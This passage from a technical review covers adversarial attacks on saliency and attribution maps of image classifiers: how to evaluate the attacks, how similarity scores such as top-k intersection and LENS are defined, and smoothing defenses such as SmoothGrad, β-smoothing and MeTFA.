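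$$5\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(x_2-1)\big)\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta(x_2-1)\big)\Big).$$

With $\beta=100$ this is about 98 at $x_2=0.99$. The search therefore increases $x_2$, and a single step of 0.02 takes it across the kink. The attacker then puts the ReLU back and computes the map at the new point, where the saliency is $(1,5)$ as before. This check is essential because success on the softplus copy alone would not show that the attack works on the network people use.

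A low $\beta$ lets the search respond to distant kinks, but it also makes the softened network's maps differ more from the real ones. If the same example starts at $x_2=0.5$, further from the kink, the derivative is 0.33 at $\beta=10$ but about $10^{-19}$ at $\beta=100$, which is too small to be useful in practice for ordinary gradient descent. In their main test, Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during each run for every method except LRP. This gave slightly better results than a fixed value. For one network, DenseNet-121, they had to raise it from 30 to 300 because at lower values the softened network's map no longer resembled the original.

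Some naive attacks still make a little progress. If the map is the gradient multiplied by the input, its derivative has a second, nonzero part that comes from the input itself. The search moves and the map changes a little, so the attack seems to be running normally. But it has no information about the kinks, where the large changes are, and a tester could easily mistake the modest result for robustness.

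### Putting the defense inside the attack

An adaptive attack on a map can only start once the defense is complete. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to evaluation on held-out test data, and if the defender changes the defense later, the attack must account for the new version. In their study of thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues first read each paper for reasons the defense might still fail, then searched its source code for more, and only then wrote attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Noise drawn afresh for every map qualifies, but a fixed random offset doesn't because an attacker can recover it by comparing outputs.

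The main change is to the loss, where the defended map $g_D$ replaces $g$. The targeted attack, for instance, then minimizes

$$\|g_D(f,x')-g_t\|^2+\gamma\,\|F(x')-F(x)\|^2 .$$

The attacker's gradient calculation should cover every stage of the defense, including any cleaning of the input or filtering of the attribution map. If a stage has no useful derivative, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as in the attack on thermometer encoding. Replacing ReLU with softplus is a milder form of this substitution.

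A new map can also change the relative sizes of the terms. A normalized map of 224 by 224 pixels has an average score of about 0.00002, so squared differences between two maps are tiny. This is presumably why Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the map error by $10^{11}$. If a defense rescales the map, the same weight could be far too large or too small.

Noppel's results show that a poor balance between the terms of the loss can make an attack look much weaker than it could be. He attacked undefended networks, trying to change the prediction and force a square into the map at the same time. His first loss rewarded the attack for pushing the network away from the correct class. That reward has no upper limit, so it outweighed the map term, and the attack forged only 23% of the maps. When he aimed at the most probable wrong class instead, the attack forged 99%. A researcher who had tried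 only the first loss on a worthless defense could have reported that the defense stopped three quarters of all forgeries. When Noppel tested defended networks, he searched for new attack settings for each one.

Randomness needs separate treatment. If the defended map averages over noisy copies of the input, the attacker averages over several draws at every step, as in the attack on ME-Net:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,d\Big(g_D(f,x),\ \tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(f,x'+\eta_k)\Big),$$

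where the $\eta_k$ are random noise. Dombrowski and colleagues used ten noisy copies when they attacked SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps in this way. It makes sense to score the finished image with fresh noise, and also to compute the defended map of the untouched image twice. Two runs of a random explainer differ even when nobody has attacked anything, and only a change beyond that difference counts as damage.

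### Checking that the attack works

A failed attack is evidence for a defense only if the attack was capable of succeeding. Carlini and colleagues collected checks for this from evaluations that had gone wrong. They wrote them for attacks on predictions, but the following carry over to maps with little change:

| Check | Warning sign | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the defense and run the same attack | The attack still fails | An error in the attack, or a part of the model that blocks it by accident |
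| Fix the defense's random draws | The attack still fails | A fault that has nothing to do with randomness |
| Double the number of steps | The map changes more | An attack that stopped too early |
| Start from at least ten random points near the image | Some starts do much better | A search that gets stuck close to the original |
| Allow larger changes to the image | The attack does worse | A faulty search |
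| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It beats the gradient attack | Masked gradients |

Forging an attribution map can take more steps than changing a prediction. For attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet predictions with a limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect convergence within 100 or 1,000 steps. Noppel measured both goals of his combined attack on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The attack on the prediction leveled off quickly, but the forged map needed at least 200 steps, and he used 500 in his final tests. A tester who reuses the step count from a prediction attack may therefore stop before the map has changed much. The tests of softplus smoothing as a defense may also have stopped too early. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked most of the smoothed maps with 500 steps, but used 1,500 for the unsmoothed ones. A smoother map may well need fewer steps, and doubling the number would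 show whether 500 was enough.

Gradient-free attacks tend to fail against randomized defenses. They are also slow, often needing more than 100,000 queries to attack a prediction. In an attack on attributions, each query requires computing a whole attribution map.

A transfer test is harder to interpret for maps than for predictions. The tester builds the altered image on a similar undefended network and tries it on the defended one. Adversarial examples for predictions often transfer, so if the transferred image succeeds where the direct attack failed, the defense is probably masking its gradients. Forged maps seem to transfer poorly. Noppel trained three networks of the same design on the same data, forged maps on each and tested the altered images on the other two. The resulting maps were no closer to the target than if he had not tried to forge them. A successful transfer still shows that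 the direct attack was weak, but the tester can conclude little from a failure. A better network for building the image is a copy of the defended one that keeps its weights and drops only the part that may be masking the gradients.

Another useful test removes the limit on how much the attack can change the image. Without that limit, an attack on a prediction must succeed on every image, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues treat any success rate below 100% as proof that the attack is faulty. An attack on the map has to keep the class the same, but it could still turn a dog on the left of the picture into a dog on the right, and a map that tracks the dog would have to move too. If even an unlimited attack cannot move the map, the attack may be faulty, or the defended map may hardly depend on the image. Noppel points out that a model with the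 same explanation for every input would get a perfect stability score, but its explanations would be useless. Comparing the maps of a few unrelated images is enough to tell the two cases apart.

The random-noise control checks both the attack and the score. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, all within the attacker's limit. If any of them beats the gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed a stronger change. For attribution maps, the control also gives a baseline for the score. In the 2017 experiments, random noise alone removed more than 70% of the pixels from the top 1,000, so an attack that leaves a 25% overlap on those networks might be doing little more than noise does.

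When several attacks pass these checks, the fair way to combine their results is image by image. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and a second succeeds on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can run both succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the best attack for each image.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list of checks mechanically. A useless defense could pass every check, and some of the strongest defenses of the time had not undergone all of them. The researchers also ask attackers to stay within the defender's stated threat model. If a defense claims to resist changes of up to 8/255, an attack that needs 16/255 shows a limit of the defense but does not refute the claim.

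### The cost of differentiating a map

Attacks on maps cost more per step than attacks on predictions, because the attacker has to differentiate something that is already a derivative. For gradient saliency and the targeted loss, the gradient of the first term is

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\|\nabla f(x')-g_t\|^2 = 2\,H(x')\,\big(\nabla f(x')-g_t\big).$$

For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, $H$ has about 23 billion entries and would take up 90 gigabytes at ordinary precision. The attack can avoid storing it because it needs only the product of $H$ with one vector. Software can compute this product by double backpropagation, which computes the map with a forward and a backward pass, then backpropagates through both. This typically takes a few times as long as computing an ordinary gradient. It also uses more memory, because the intermediate results of both passes have to stay available. Methods that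 need $H$ itself can't use this shortcut. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, note that earlier estimates of worst-case map changes relied on the Hessian's eigenvalues and became intractable for large images.

The defense multiplies the computation again. An attack on ten noisy copies needs ten double backpropagations per step, or 15,000 for a run of 1,500 steps. Ten random starts bring that to 150,000 for a single image. Integrated Gradients multiplies the computation even without a defense, since Dombrowski and colleagues approximated its integral with 30 gradients.

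Measurements of computing time are harder to find. Noppel reported that each pass through the training data took 91 seconds with ordinary adversarial training and 607 seconds when the attacks also targeted the attribution map. The second version used more attack steps, and each step was slower, so the difference doesn't isolate the time added by double backpropagation. The measurements also come from GradCAM, one of the faster attribution methods, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Repeating his full comparison of defenses, including training and the search for attack settings, would take about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics processors.

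## How the success of an attack is scored

Researchers score an attack on an attribution map by comparing the maps from before and after the attack, both of what looks like the same image. They use at least seven different scores, and none measures every difference between the maps.

### Seven similarity scores

Let $a$ be the original map and $b$ the map after the attack, each with $n$ scores. Let $S_k$ and $T_k$ be the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring features in $a$ and $b$, respectively.

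| Score | How to compute it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | $\#(S_k\cap T_k)/k$ | Order within the top $k$, and everything below it |
| Kendall rank correlation | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in opposite order, divided by all pairs | Sizes of the scores |
| Spearman rank correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | Sizes of the scores |
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of $a$ and $b$, divided by both standard deviations | Overall scale, and any constant added to every score |
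| Cosine similarity | $a^\top b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$ | Overall scale |
| Mean squared error | $\frac1n\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$ | Whether the error is in one feature or spread over many |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Average over small windows of the expression below | Relations between distant parts of the image |

For each window, SSIM combines the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of the two maps, with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ to avoid division by zero:

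$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}.$$

Papers on attacks mostly report top-k intersection and a rank correlation. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution maps depend on their settings, used SSIM to measure how much heatmaps vary with the random seed.

Kendall's correlation can follow two conventions. Wang and Kong describe it as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which runs from 0 to 1. The usual coefficient, given in the table, runs from $-1$ to 1. A score of 0.75 on the first scale is 0.5 on the second.

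Rank correlations also give the order of two irrelevant features as much weight as the order of two important ones. Suppose a loan model has 30 features, race ranks first, and an attack moves it to last place without reordering the others. Only 29 of the 435 pairs change order, so Kendall's correlation is still 0.87. Spearman's is 0.81, and the top-10 intersection is 0.9. A defense that allowed this attack could score well on all three measures, even though an auditor looking for discrimination would no longer see that race was the most important feature.

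### Three pixels that move by one position

It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, where measured similarity drops sharply although the map looks almost the same. Suppose three isolated pixels in a 10 by 10 map score 1 and the rest score 0, and an attack moves each of the three one position to the right. The top-3 intersection and cosine similarity both fall from 1 to 0, and the three correlations fall from 1 to about $-0.03$ (with the usual correction for ties).

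All five values would be the same if the attack had moved the three pixels to the far side of the image, because these scores compare pixels position by position and don't account for which positions are neighbors. Mean squared error doesn't either, and by that measure a blank map (0.03) is closer to the original than the shifted map is (0.06). SSIM does distinguish a short move from a long one, because a short move affects fewer windows, but its values inside the affected windows still indicate almost no similarity.

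### When random noise looks like an attack

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue that such scores have made attribution maps look more fragile than they are. If many pixels have nearly equal attributions, a little noise changes which of them reach the top 1,000. Top-k intersection counts every swap as a loss, even when a pixel's immediate neighbor takes its place.

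Random changes can look like a strong attack when success is scored by top-k intersection. On Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, random noise cut the top-100 intersection for Integrated Gradients to 0.54. The center-of-mass attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which searches for damaging changes, cut it only to 0.56. On MNIST, adding one fixed noise pattern to every digit did about as much damage as that attack (0.59 against 0.58). The comparison somewhat disadvantages the attack, which is designed to move the map's center rather than replace its top pixels.

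Kamath and colleagues propose scores that tolerate short moves, which they call LENS, for "locality-sensitive". Let $N_w(S)$ be all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $S$. Then

$$\text{precision}_w=\frac{\#(S_k\cap N_w(T_k))}{k},\qquad \text{recall}_w=\frac{\#(T_k\cap N_w(S_k))}{k}.$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. Recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w=0$, both equal the ordinary top-k intersection. In the three-pixel example, both are 1 at $w=1$. The LENS version of the rank correlations averages each map over windows of $2w+1$ by $2w+1$ pixels before ranking the results.

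The experiments covered digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST), traffic signs, flowers and ImageNet photographs. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion MNIST and 8/255 on the traffic signs and flowers. The table gives average scores for Integrated Gradients on normally trained networks, with $k=100$ for MNIST and Fashion MNIST and $k=1{,}000$ for the other datasets. The searched attack is the one Ghorbani and colleagues designed to lower the scores of the top pixels.

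| Dataset | Change to the image | Top-k intersection | LENS precision | LENS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ($w=1$) | Searched attack | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| | Random noise | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Fashion MNIST ($w=1$) | Searched attack | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| | Random noise | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Flower ($w=2$) | Searched attack | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| | Random noise | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
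| ImageNet ($w=3$) | Searched attack | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| | Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the new scores, the attack's measured effect almost disappears on Fashion MNIST but not on ImageNet, where about 72% of the new top pixels lie more than three positions from any original one, compared with 15% under noise. The new scores therefore separate the attack from noise better than top-k intersection does. This supports the paper's complaint about noise, but not its broader conclusion that attributions only appear fragile because of the scores.

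The high values on small images also need a baseline. On a 28-by-28-pixel image, 100 randomly scattered pixels and their immediate neighbors cover about 71% of the area, so two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would score about 0.7. Precision is the higher of the two scores on MNIST, and it stays at 0.94 even though 38% of the new top pixels are not next to any original one. Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window can never make two maps look less similar, and with a wide enough window every pair scores 1. A tester should therefore fix $w$ in advance and also report the score for maps of unrelated images.

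The paper's second proposal changes the map as well as the score. It picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes that pixel's neighborhood, picks the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and repeats until it has $k$ spread-out pixels. For one attacked flower photograph, the ordinary top-1,000 intersection was 0.14 and LENS recall at $w=2$ was 0.40. With spread-out pixels, recall rose to 0.95. Much of that 0.95 may be due to chance, because 1,000 randomly scattered pixels with 5 by 5 windows already cover about 79% of a 128 by 128 image, and spread-out pixels tend to cover more.

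Kamath and colleagues also showed people a flower image with two maps, one from the original image and one from a noisy or attacked copy. They counted 70.37% of the responses as agreeing with LENS precision and 29.63% as agreeing with top-k intersection. A response counted for LENS precision if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both related to the image, or preferred the altered image's map. Only a preference for the original image's map counted for top-k intersection. The survey is weak evidence for LENS precision, the more tolerant score, because someone who saw a clear difference between the maps could still be counted as supporting it.

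Finally, they rewrote the attack to lower LENS precision directly. The new attack did worse than the original, even at lowering LENS precision. They conclude that attacks on such scores may need fundamentally different ideas. Since the original attack was built for a different objective, the result also suggests that the new attack's search failed, perhaps because pixels enter and leave the top $k$ in jumps that gradients don't capture. The LENS values in the table come from attacks that did not aim at LENS, so a better search could lower them.

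An attack's success can therefore be overstated, just as a defense's can, if noise alone would have lowered the score as much. The choice of score can also change how two models compare. With random noise on ImageNet, the top-k intersection for gradient saliency was 0.38 on an ordinary network and 0.17 on an adversarially trained one. LENS recall at $w=3$ was 0.79 and 0.72, a much smaller difference.

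### A constant map is perfectly stable

All these scores measure stability, and a map that never changes is perfectly stable but useless. It can even look plausible. A bright disk in the middle of every picture would often cover the subject, since photographers tend to center it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made the point with a measure called max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a distance $r$ of the input:

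$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert g(f,y)-g(f,x)\rVert .$$

Its lowest possible value is zero, and any constant explanation reaches it.

In practice, researchers estimate max-sensitivity from random samples. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) used 50 per image, and *FRInGe* (2026) used 10, describing the result as an approximation, not a worst-case bound. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who searches for a perturbation can't change the attribution much.

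A robustness score needs a faithfulness check beside it, meaning a test of whether the map describes what the model does. Yeh and colleagues offer infidelity for this. It subtracts a change $I$ from the input and compares the resulting drop in the prediction with the drop that the map implies:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top g(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1$, the input is $(1,1)$, and $I$ removes one of the two features at random. Gradient saliency gives $(3,0)$, which predicts the drop in $f$ exactly in both cases, so its infidelity is 0. A constant map of $(1,1)$ predicts a drop of 1 in both cases, but the true drops are 3 and 0, so its infidelity is 2.5. Unlike most stability scores, infidelity depends on the map's scale. If a tester first divides the correct map by its total, it becomes $(1,0)$ and its infidelity rises to 2, only slightly better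 than the constant map's 2.5. Testers therefore have to compute infidelity before normalizing the map.

The result also depends on the choice of $I$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes infidelity and max-sensitivity as standard, and notes that Gaussian changes test robustness to noise while sparse ones test the removal of features. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single features, and that Shapley values are optimal for one particular distribution over sets of features. For images they suggest removing square patches, because a missing pixel's neighbors still carry most of its information. A defender who picks $I$ after seeing the results could make almost any method look faithful. The check also queries the model on altered inputs, so a scaffolded model could distort its result too.

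The most informative comparison is between the defended and undefended maps of the same model, with the same $I$. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) recommends maximizing robustness subject to a limit on unfaithfulness. It warns that a strict cap on how fast a map may change also suppresses the changes it should show where the prediction changes. Robustness and faithfulness do not always conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both sensitivity and infidelity in most cases.

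### What authors mean by "robust"

Two papers can use the same score and still test different claims. Noppel and Wressnegger break each definition of robustness into a restriction, which selects the pairs of inputs to compare, and a constraint, which the maps for those inputs must satisfy. The restriction may select pairs within a distance $\delta$ of each other, pairs with the same predicted class, pairs that meet both conditions, or all pairs. The constraint may require the maps to be identical, to differ by at most $\epsilon$, or to differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs (a Lipschitz condition). All three constraints allow for differences in overall scale.

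That makes twelve definitions. Noppel and Wressnegger consider three of them too strict to be relevant. One of the three requires similar maps for all inputs, however different the inputs are, which comes close to requiring a constant map.

Some definitions imply others. If maps change by at most $K=20$ times the distance between inputs, then inputs within $\delta=0.01$ of each other have maps that differ by at most $K\delta=0.2$. The reverse does not hold, because two nearly identical inputs can have maps that differ by 0.2, which meets the second limit but breaks the first. A defense can also satisfy a definition around one tested input but not everywhere.

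Noppel and Wressnegger found that authors use "attributional robustness" for several of these definitions. Wang and colleagues (2020) use it for the Lipschitz condition, which doesn't require the class to stay the same. Ivankay and colleagues, and Sarkar and colleagues, mean that the map changes little between nearby inputs of the same class. A defense could meet this second definition and still give no protection against an attacker who changes the prediction and the map together. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) adds another meaning, comparing inputs that the model treats as similar rather than inputs from an adversarial attack.

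Papers also use the same name for different scores. The "Max Sensitivity" in *FRInGe* divides the change in the map by the size of the change in the input. Yeh and colleagues treat that ratio as a separate, Lipschitz measure, so the two papers' Max Sensitivity values are on different scales and can't be meaningfully compared.

Noppel and Wressnegger also caution that rank-based scores may lack the properties of a true distance, which matters for proofs that add up small steps. The LENS scores have this problem. If the three isolated pixels from the earlier example move one position to the right, and then one more, precision and recall with $w=1$ are 1 for each step but 0 between the first map and the last.

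## Averaging over noise or over methods

A saliency map is the gradient at one point, and attacks on it move the image a short distance to a point where the gradient is different. If a map averages many gradients, a short move should change it less. Some researchers average over noisy copies of the input, or soften the network's activation functions, which has nearly the same effect. Others average the maps of several attribution methods. In published tests, averaging usually made a map harder to forge, but attackers who targeted the average still made progress.

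### Smoothing one map

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad in 2017 to remove visual noise from saliency maps, not to stop attackers. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the usual reasoning: the gradient may fluctuate sharply over small distances, so its average over a neighborhood means more than its value at one point. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the SmoothGrad map is

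$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)}\big[\nabla f(x+\eta)\big]\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla f(x+\eta_i).$$

The two-input network $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2-1)$, whose plain saliency jumps from $(1,0)$ to $(1,5)$ as $x_2$ passes 1, is a convenient test. Add noise with $\sigma=0.1$. Some copies land beyond the kink and get a second score of 5, and the rest get 0. The smoothed second score is therefore 5 times the share of copies beyond the kink,

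$$5\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2-1}{0.1}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Move of $x_2$ | Plain second score | Smoothed second score | Smoothed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.01 | 0 to 5 | 2.30 to 2.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 5 | 0.79 to 4.21 | 3.4 |

Smoothing makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. The short move that was enough to forge the plain map now gains the attacker only 0.40, but a move ten times as long still achieves most of the change. The longer move also disturbs the prediction more, raising the output from 1 to 1.5 instead of 1.05. To hold the output at 1, the attacker would also have to lower $x_1$ by 0.5.

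SmoothGrad's randomness can hide a change of that size. With ten noisy copies, the smoothed score at $x_2=0.99$ has a standard deviation of 0.79 across runs, about twice the gain from the short move.

The noise need not be Gaussian. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (NeurIPS 2020) used a uniform distribution centered on the input. Wang and Kong draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius $r$:

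$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(B_r)}\int_{B_r} g(f,x+\eta)\,d\eta .$$

Here $g$ can be gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients or another gradient-based method. Wang and Kong chose this shape because it lets them prove limits on how much the smoothed map's direction can change.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which requires less computation. The original network makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus in place of ReLU produces the map. The defender keeps this substitution, which attackers use only during their search, and chooses a much smaller $\beta$. Values around 1 worked well in practice. In the two-input example, the second score becomes $5\sigma(\beta(x_2-1))$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, so it rises gradually instead of jumping.

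For a network with a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input, where the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. This distribution resembles a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$ when the unit's weight vector has length 1. In the example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 17. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, although the two methods produce similar-looking maps there. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each, so β-smoothing saves computation for both the defender and the attacker.

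### The curvature bound

β-smoothing comes from a geometric argument. An attacker who keeps the output constant has to stay on the surface $S$ of all inputs with that output. The gradient at any point of $S$ is perpendicular to the surface, so its direction can change only where the surface bends. Let $h(x)=\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ be that direction. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a softplus network and two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on $S$,

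$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d_S(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that region, $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the points, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem also assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum.

The proof first bounds the Hessian. Differentiating a softplus network twice produces one factor of $\beta$, and the norms of the weight matrices limit everything else, so the Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a constant. Dividing by the smallest gradient length gives a limit on the curvature of the surface. Along a path on the surface, the gradient can turn by at most that curvature per unit of length, which gives the bound.

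In the two-input example, $C$ is about one third. Across the kink, the plain map's direction changes from $(1,0)$ to about $(0.20,\,0.98)$, a distance of 1.27. At $\beta=100$ the bound permits a change that large within 0.04 of the starting point, while at $\beta=1$ an attacker would have to move the input by at least 3.8.

The bound does not guarantee such a distance for a real network. The constant in the proof contains products of weight norms over the layers, and if sixteen layers each had a norm of 10, one such product would be $10^{16}$. The bound also uses distance along the surface, so it permits very different maps for two images that look the same but lie far apart on a strongly curved surface. The theorem covers only gradient saliency, and only moves that leave the output exactly unchanged. It explains why a smaller $\beta$ should help, but how much it helps on a given network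 has to be tested.

### Changes to the unattacked map

At $x_2=0.99$ the second input has no local influence on $f$, so the plain score of 0 is correct, but SmoothGrad gives it 2.30. At $x_2=0.5$, well away from the kink, β-smoothing with $\beta=1$ still gives the second input a score of 1.9. SmoothGrad measures the average behavior of the network in a neighborhood, and β-smoothing measures the behavior of a softened copy of the network. An auditor may prefer these measures, but should know that they differ from local influence on the original network. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, argue that β-smoothing defeats the purpose of the explanation because it uses one network to classify and another to explain.

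More smoothing eventually makes a map useless. Wang and Kong note that as the radius tends to infinity, the neighborhoods of any two inputs overlap completely and their smoothed maps become the same. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), the preprint of their paper, Yeh and colleagues increased SmoothGrad's radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST. Sensitivity fell as the radius grew, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A defender who reports only robustness at a large radius therefore leaves out the rise in infidelity.

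### The first attacks on smoothed maps

Dombrowski and colleagues began with a static test. They forged maps on the unsmoothed network, then lowered $\beta$ on the finished images. This largely restored the original maps for all six attribution methods. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. However, it is easier to recover from an attack aimed at a different map, and they recognized that an informed attacker would target the smoothed map directly.

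They therefore ran 100 targeted attacks on smoothed maps, comparing plain, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed versions of gradient saliency and LRP. SmoothGrad averaged ten noisy copies, and β-smoothing used $\beta=0.8$. For most images, the forged smoothed map resembled the target less than the forged plain map did, as measured by mean squared error, SSIM and Pearson correlation. The attacks changed the images about as much as they had without smoothing, or more. β-smoothing also helped with the other four attribution methods.

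This attack was adaptive in the most important respect, because its loss included the defended map. Masked gradients are also less of a worry than on a ReLU network, since a softplus network has usable second derivatives everywhere. But the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for fewer iterations and, for every method except LRP, used a quarter to a half of the learning rate used on plain maps. A map that changes slowly may well need larger steps.

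The SmoothGrad test is stronger on this point. The attack on gradient saliency kept its 1,500 steps and used three times the original learning rate, but it still did worse than the attack on the plain map. Since β-smoothing and SmoothGrad performed about equally well, the small budget probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of β-smoothing, though it could explain part of it. A rerun with more steps, several learning rates and random starts would show how much of the benefit comes from the small budget. It should also limit the change to the image, which this attack doesn't do, and look for the most damaging map within that limit.

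### Shifts and other non-additive changes

Additive perturbations add a small number to each input value, and a limit such as 8/255 keeps them hard to see. An attacker can also shift an image slightly, rotate it or alter its colors. A person may not notice a shift of one pixel, but the pixel values can change a great deal. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels with one sharp vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 672 values by the full range, a Euclidean distance of about 26. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12.

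Smoothing limits how much the map changes per unit of distance, so it offers little protection when an unnoticeable change to the input covers a long distance. The curvature bound also grows with the length of the path, and a path along the surface is never shorter than the straight line between its endpoints.

*On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) tested this weakness in approaches that smooth the map and approaches that smooth the network's decision surface. The smoothed explanations were robust primarily against additive attacks, and a combination of additive and non-additive perturbations could still manipulate them. They were better than the plain gradient in some settings and worse in others. This result matters because the researchers set out to evaluate smoothing, not to propose it. It contradicts any general claim that smoothed maps resist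 unnoticeable changes, but leaves open the narrower claim that they resist small additive ones.

The damage from such an attack is harder to score. If an attacker moves a dog three pixels to the right, a correct map moves with it. Comparing the two maps position by position would count this as damage, as it did when the three isolated pixels moved by one position. A fair test applies the same shift or rotation to the original map before comparing, and counts only the remaining difference. Recoloring doesn't require this step because nothing in the picture moves. The test should also report the score for the non-additive change alone, with no search for a damaging one. A percentage for a combined attack is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these comparisons produced it.

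### Averaging only the middle scores

Because SmoothGrad takes a mean, a single noisy copy in ten can dominate the map if its gradient is huge. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, proposed MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), which computes a map for each noisy copy, sorts each feature's scores and averages only those near the median. MeTFA works with any attribution method.

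A statistical test decides which scores to keep. Each sampled score has an even chance of lying above the median, so the number above it behaves like the number of heads in $N$ coin tosses. For a confidence level $\alpha$, MeTFA finds the largest $k_1$ with

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k_1}\binom{N}{i}\,0.5^N\le\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

and averages the scores ranked from $k_1+1$ to $N-k_1-1$. With the default settings, $N=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $k_1$ is 1, and MeTFA averages the second to eighth lowest scores.

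On a ResNet-50 image network with noisy inputs, MeTFA's maps varied 5% to 11% less than SmoothGrad's. But a median can do worse than a mean at an isolated kink. In the two-input example, 46% of the noisy copies score 5 when $x_2=0.99$, and 54% do when $x_2=1.01$, so the median jumps from 0 to 5, as the undefended score does. With ten copies, MeTFA reduces the jump to about 0.56, compared with 0.40 for SmoothGrad, but as the number of copies grows, its score converges to the median, which gives no protection here. Real networks have many kinks, so their scores are less likely to split into two groups, and the ResNet-50 result suggests that this problem does not dominate.

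MeTFA's theoretical guarantees concern sampling error, meaning how far the estimated median may be from the true median around a given input. They do not settle whether an attacker can succeed, because an attacker changes the input, and the true median around the new input can be different. MeTFA would then accurately estimate a manipulated map.

Gan and colleagues tested this with attacks on 100 ImageNet images. They used LRP, CAM (a relative of GradCAM) and MASK (which finds an important region by optimization). Their adaptive attacker knew every setting of MeTFA and minimized

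$$w_1\|g_M(f,x')-g_t\|+w_2\|g(f,x')-g_t\|+w_3\,|f_c(x')-f_c(x)|+w_4\|x'-x\|,$$

where $g_M$ is the MeTFA map, $g$ is the plain map, $g_t$ is the target, $f_c$ is the score of the class the attacker wants, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set the balance. The table gives the average absolute difference per pixel between the forged map and the target, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

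| Attack and map | CAM | LRP | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack, plain map | 0.0934 | 0.0340 | 0.1453 |
| Static attack, MeTFA map | 0.2785 | 0.0657 | 0.1667 |
| Adaptive attack, MeTFA map | 0.1705 | 0.0635 | 0.1648 |

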